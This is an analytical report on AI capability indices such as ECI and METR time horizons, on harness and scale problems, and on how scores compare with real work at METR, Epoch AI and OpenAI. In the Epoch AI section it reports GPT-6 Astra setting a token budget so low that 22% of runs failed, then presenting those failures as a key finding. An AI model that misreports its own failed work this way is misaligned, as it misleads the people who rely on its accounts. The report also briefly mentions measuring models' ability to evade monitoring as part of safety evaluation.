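According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. A lower loss normally indicates a better model, but GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and also a lower AECI score, 137 compared with 149. A limit based only on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more advanced model. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

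METR has used the AECI to look for such a speed-up. It estimated that progress on the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Better harnesses could also have raised scores on the internal benchmarks, and outsiders cannot check by how much.

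### What happens to harness differences

Epoch AI runs some of ECI's benchmarks itself and takes the rest from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the outside sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. This matters if the differences between harnesses follow a pattern.

Suppose a harness changes a model's effective capability on benchmark b by h_mb, so that the expected score becomes

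1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m + h_mb − D_b))).

If these changes are independent across benchmarks, they mostly cancel. With a typical change of 5 ECI points and 25 equally informative benchmarks, the error in the model's index value would be about 5 / √25 = 1 point. If every model gets the same boost, the fitted benchmark difficulties fall and the gaps between models don't change. But if one developer's harness adds 5 points on every benchmark, the model's index value rises by the full 5 points, and adding more benchmarks doesn't reduce the error.

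A 10-point rise in pass rate, from 45% to 55%, corresponds to about 5 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 2 on one with ARC-AGI's. Epoch AI found that the best ECI value has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. A harness that added 10 points to the pass rate on every benchmark could therefore look like seven weeks to four months of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many of ECI's benchmarks are plain questions, where the harness has little effect.

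Ho and colleagues looked for a related bias by fitting the scale separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and to benchmarks they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison could detect tuning for particular benchmarks, but not a harness that raised scores equally on both groups.

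Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, and the two indices handle them differently. Artificial Analysis averages repeated runs in its own set-up. Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and provider, because it wants to measure the upper end of what a model can do. Taking the highest score favours models that people have tested in more settings. A model's best results may also come from different settings on different benchmarks, so the index value may reflect a combination of settings that no user could run.

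Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may report only their best results, but says that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this problem. Epoch AI also corrects for some faulty graders. For example, the first version of the FrontierMath benchmark had errors in 43% of its main problems, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the highest possible score and converts a raw score of 30% to 53%.

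### Are equal steps equal amounts of progress?

ECI and METR's time horizons describe much the same data, although ECI rises roughly in a straight line within each generation of models and time horizons rise exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), and Epoch AI says that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when ECI launched. To decide which trend shows the true speed of progress, one would need a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in capability.

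Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no scale measures capability in equal intervals. Unlike degrees on a thermometer, marks on a maths test don't represent equal steps. If one pupil gets six questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better. A score can put people or models in the right order even if it is only loosely related to ability. Measuring the size of the gaps between them requires a much closer relationship, both between the score and the trait it measures and between that trait and whatever people care about.

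The distances in ECI come from its assumed S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 85% to 95% counts for three times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends, on which the two rises count equally. It predicted held-out scores about as well, so the data don't determine which distances are right.

Gregory Lewis considers this a fairly small problem in practice, because ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. He worries more that people design benchmarks around current models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, scores could keep rising just as fast. The fit can reveal this slowdown only if we assume that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the fit gives only the order of the models.

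He makes a similar case about time horizons. If capability were proportional to the horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for models, although their own difficulty scale depends on a similar curve.

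Epoch AI, by contrast, says that the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. The scale is linear in the sense that, under the formula, 10 points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. On WeirdML that factor is about 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

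Gregory Lewis accepts that odds can give a proper scale for winning games, because winning is most of being good at a game. But he objects that being good at benchmarks is not the same as being capable. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what an ECI score represents. If the assumed curve is right, ECI can have equal intervals as a summary of benchmark results, but nobody has shown that those intervals correspond to equal differences in general capability.

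### Rankings and trends

Rankings hold despite this objection as long as the gaps are large. In Epoch AI's data, o3 has an ECI of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5), and the older o1 has 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). The intervals don't overlap, so o3 is very likely ahead on these benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, has an interval that overlaps both, so its place between them is less certain. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to get better-justified intervals (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But an interval based on the scatter of scores can't show whether a harness raised all of them.

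Trends are also informative if the method stays the same. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. When they refitted the scale 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also found that progress was nearly twice as fast from April 2024 onward. That finding is less secure, because in simulations with no acceleration, their test gave a false positive 38% of the time on average.

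Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly by checking which of eight growth curves best predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, where reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. This held after Epoch AI adjusted for how often companies release models. Gregory Lewis suggests that a shared measurement flaw could produce the acceleration in both ECI and time horizons. The two are also no longer fully independent, because ECI now includes METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks.

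Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such a restricted set-up. Epoch AI could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. If Epoch AI's suggestion is right, some of the acceleration on the other measures depends on giving models tools and fewer restrictions, and an index can't separate that part from improvement in the models themselves.

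## How well do scores predict performance in real work?

Most benchmark tasks leave out things that make paid work hard, which limits how informative an index based on them can be. In a real company, the invoice fault would surface when a customer complained that a total was a cent off, rather than as a failing test. The programmer would have to find out whether the customer was right, ask the accountants which rounding rule applies, and notice that another program relies on the old totals. Someone would then have to decide what to do about the invoices already sent.

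Kwa and colleagues listed differences of this kind when they introduced time horizons, and Transformer's critical essay quotes them. With a point from the newsletter Understanding AI, the main ones are:

- The goal is clear, and the task is self-contained.
- A program can check the result, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much judgment it needs.
- There are no colleagues or competitors. None of METR's original tasks involved another agent.
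- The task needs little background knowledge. METR designed its tasks this way, though people in a sample of its recordings still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know.
- Mistakes rarely have a lasting cost. Few of METR's tasks punish a single error, partly because such tasks would make human times more expensive to collect.

No model passed more than 30% of the messier half of METR's original tasks. The Transformer essay argues that METR should have made this its main result. But the messier tasks may also have been longer, so messiness may not fully explain the low scores.

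The field of work can matter even more. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR also mentions SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not predict whether models could do it, even though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. METR does not explain this result.

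### Would maintainers merge the patches?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) tested whether maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project's code, would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. The researchers mixed in patches written by people, according to the trade publication LeadDev.

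Dividing the agents' acceptance rate by the rate for the human patches corrects for strict or inconsistent reviewers. Suppose the maintainers accept 40 of 100 agent patches that pass the tests, and only 80 of 100 human patches that their projects had already merged. The agents' adjusted acceptance rate is then 40/80, or 50%.

After such an adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches. LeadDev gives a range of half to two thirds, depending on the model. A summary on daily.dev lists the reasons as poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to meet the issue's requirements. Better tests could catch the last two faults, but code quality is harder to test.

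The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. The tests also reject some correct patches, as OpenAI found in its audits, and a figure that covers only patches that passed the tests excludes these.

According to daily.dev, maintainers' merge rates were about half the agents' benchmark scores, an average of 24 percentage points lower. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and it isn't clear how to apply the result to newer ones. For an agent that scores 80%, subtracting 24 points gives a merge rate of 56%, while halving gives 40%. The study also found weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores.

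Open-source projects may even be a favourable case for agents. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which reports an earlier comparison of automatic and human grading, explains that all communication in the chosen projects happens in public, so an agent can solve the issues without extra context. METR also set up a working development environment for every task. In a private code base, a colleague may be the only person who knows the reason for an odd piece of code.

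### METR's judgment tasks

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments.

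According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are consistent only if METR's bar is lower than usefulness, or if they cover different sets of models. METR's title emphasizes that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure", while the news headline says that models lag on judgment.

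A count of useful designs can stay the same even as the designs improve. Suppose reviewers score designs from 0 to 10 and would use any that score at least 7. If one generation of models always scores 3, the next 5 and the next 6.5, the count is zero for all three. The article also gives no result for people doing the same assignment, so readers can't tell how many designs by METR's own researchers would have passed.

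The second task did have a human comparison, and the models fell short of it. The test was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR had used on an Anthropic model in September. According to Epoch AI, it contains 560 texts, each defending a position in a field such as philosophy or decision theory, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated every argument, giving 2,140 ratings in all. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they show no such tendency.

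Each argument has fewer than 1.5 ratings on average, so much of the scatter comes from variation in the experts' ratings. If two experts' ratings typically correlate at 0.5, even a model that matched the average expert opinion exactly would correlate with a single expert's ratings at only about 0.71 (√0.5). But this variation would lower a human expert's score too, so it doesn't easily explain why people did better.

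One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes that models are typically worse at questions whose answers can't be checked empirically or mathematically, and that reducing the risks of advanced AI involves many such questions. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

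### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving models its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but every task would have needed revision or gone back to its author. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, but it produced a cluttered one.

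An agent that scores 65% may automate less than 65% of the job. The requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and the more requirements a task has, the less likely the agent is to meet them all. If a task had ten requirements and an agent met each independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82% per requirement, the figure would be 14%.

In a second round in November, none of six models met the standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

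The index predicted performance better for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 had 164, and they tied on Epoch AI's tasks in October. Despite their close scores, the models had different strengths. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on an index built only from software benchmarks, while Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics index. A similar split might explain part of the 17-point gap in November, but the tasks come from one organisation, and its own staff did the grading.

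The finding that no model met the standard also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch AI removed a basic chart task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing in future rounds even as more of the work is automated.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

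The largest body of evidence from real work is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Tests can check serving code too, so automatic checking can't fully explain the gap. The two kinds of task may also differ in length.

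An AI agent judged success in OpenAI's earlier figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that this agent left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If those sessions failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high. In the same report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

The November figures by task length allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the November figures, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

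| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite. But METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is roughly 18 times as long as the implied one. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Two points determine each curve exactly, which leaves no data to check the fit. The 80% figures are also extrapolated far outside the range of the data.

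Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons he derives from models' ECI values are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam concludes that such charts are badly misleading about current capabilities and future growth.

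Naam's 33-fold gap could exist even if METR's measurements are correct. METR's human times come from newcomers to a project, and maintainers can be 5 to 18 times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same work would get a much shorter time estimate. Naam also discusses the objection that some assignments may be impossible. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier time-horizon example, making 15% of tasks impossible would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about 5, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. Together, these two effects could account for the whole gap, though nobody has measured either of them in OpenAI's data.

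Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability and could fall. For this reason, OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

### Useful work has grown along with the scores

The share of two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone doubled in seven months, so higher benchmark scores did come with more useful work. The September report includes other signs of this. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organization. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though available computing power had also grown. Fewer researchers came to several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work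 on other system improvements. But high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did.

EconoTimes reports a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical and OpenAI sells these agents, so the answer may overstate their value, but it would be strange if they were useful only on benchmarks.

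The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which agents updated or sped up old scientific programs. Much of the human effort moved from writing code to checking results, because the agents couldn't judge whether the science was right.

Field results depend on who picks the tasks. Early testers at Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks they chose themselves and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. Epoch AI's staff found the same model's work below their standard on every task in the test. Benchmark builders usually choose hard tasks on purpose. METR's January note says they mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years.

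Even two tests of valuable professional work can have different top models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite the model's poor results in software engineering, while Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's test by 17 points. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Its makers chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate.

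The harness still matters outside benchmarks. METR says that more elicitation or human feedback might make agents more useful than its merge study suggests. OpenAI lists changes to its harnesses among the possible reasons for its researchers' rising use of agents. A company's success rate therefore depends on its models, its harness and how its staff delegate work, and another company may not get the same result with the same model.

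### Buyers, forecasters and safety evaluators

A buyer can use a large lead on similar tasks, in the harness the company will use, to decide which agents to try. The score doesn't show how much of the work will be usable. That depends on the success rate p on the company's own tasks, the time T a person needs for the task, and the time r needed to review the agent's result. If a person has to redo every failed task from scratch, the expected human time is

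r + (1 − p) × T,

which is less than T only when p is greater than r/T. For a three-hour task with a 45-minute review, the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At OpenAI's 79% for monitoring, it would save about an hour and 37 minutes per task, and at the 25% for serving code it would save nothing. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they miss some, the cost of those mistakes can easily outweigh the time saved.

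Forecasters have the strongest evidence for trends in software and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in these two fields, where answers are easy to check and developers have trained models heavily. Progress may be slower elsewhere. OpenAI's data suggest that horizons for real assignments can double about as fast as METR's and still be much shorter. A forecast of when AI will take over a month-long project therefore needs a starting point measured on real work, and a forecast that requires high reliability may also need a different growth rate.

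For a safety evaluator, success on a dangerous task is much more informative than failure, which may be due to the harness, the budget or a bad test. A high score can also leave the upper limit of a model's capabilities unknown. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, METR (2026) reports that it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper bound. On a separate open-ended research task, though, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

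METR now combines benchmarks with other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, including LMCA and an open-ended research task that ends in a written report. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Much of this evidence comes from the developer, which could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.
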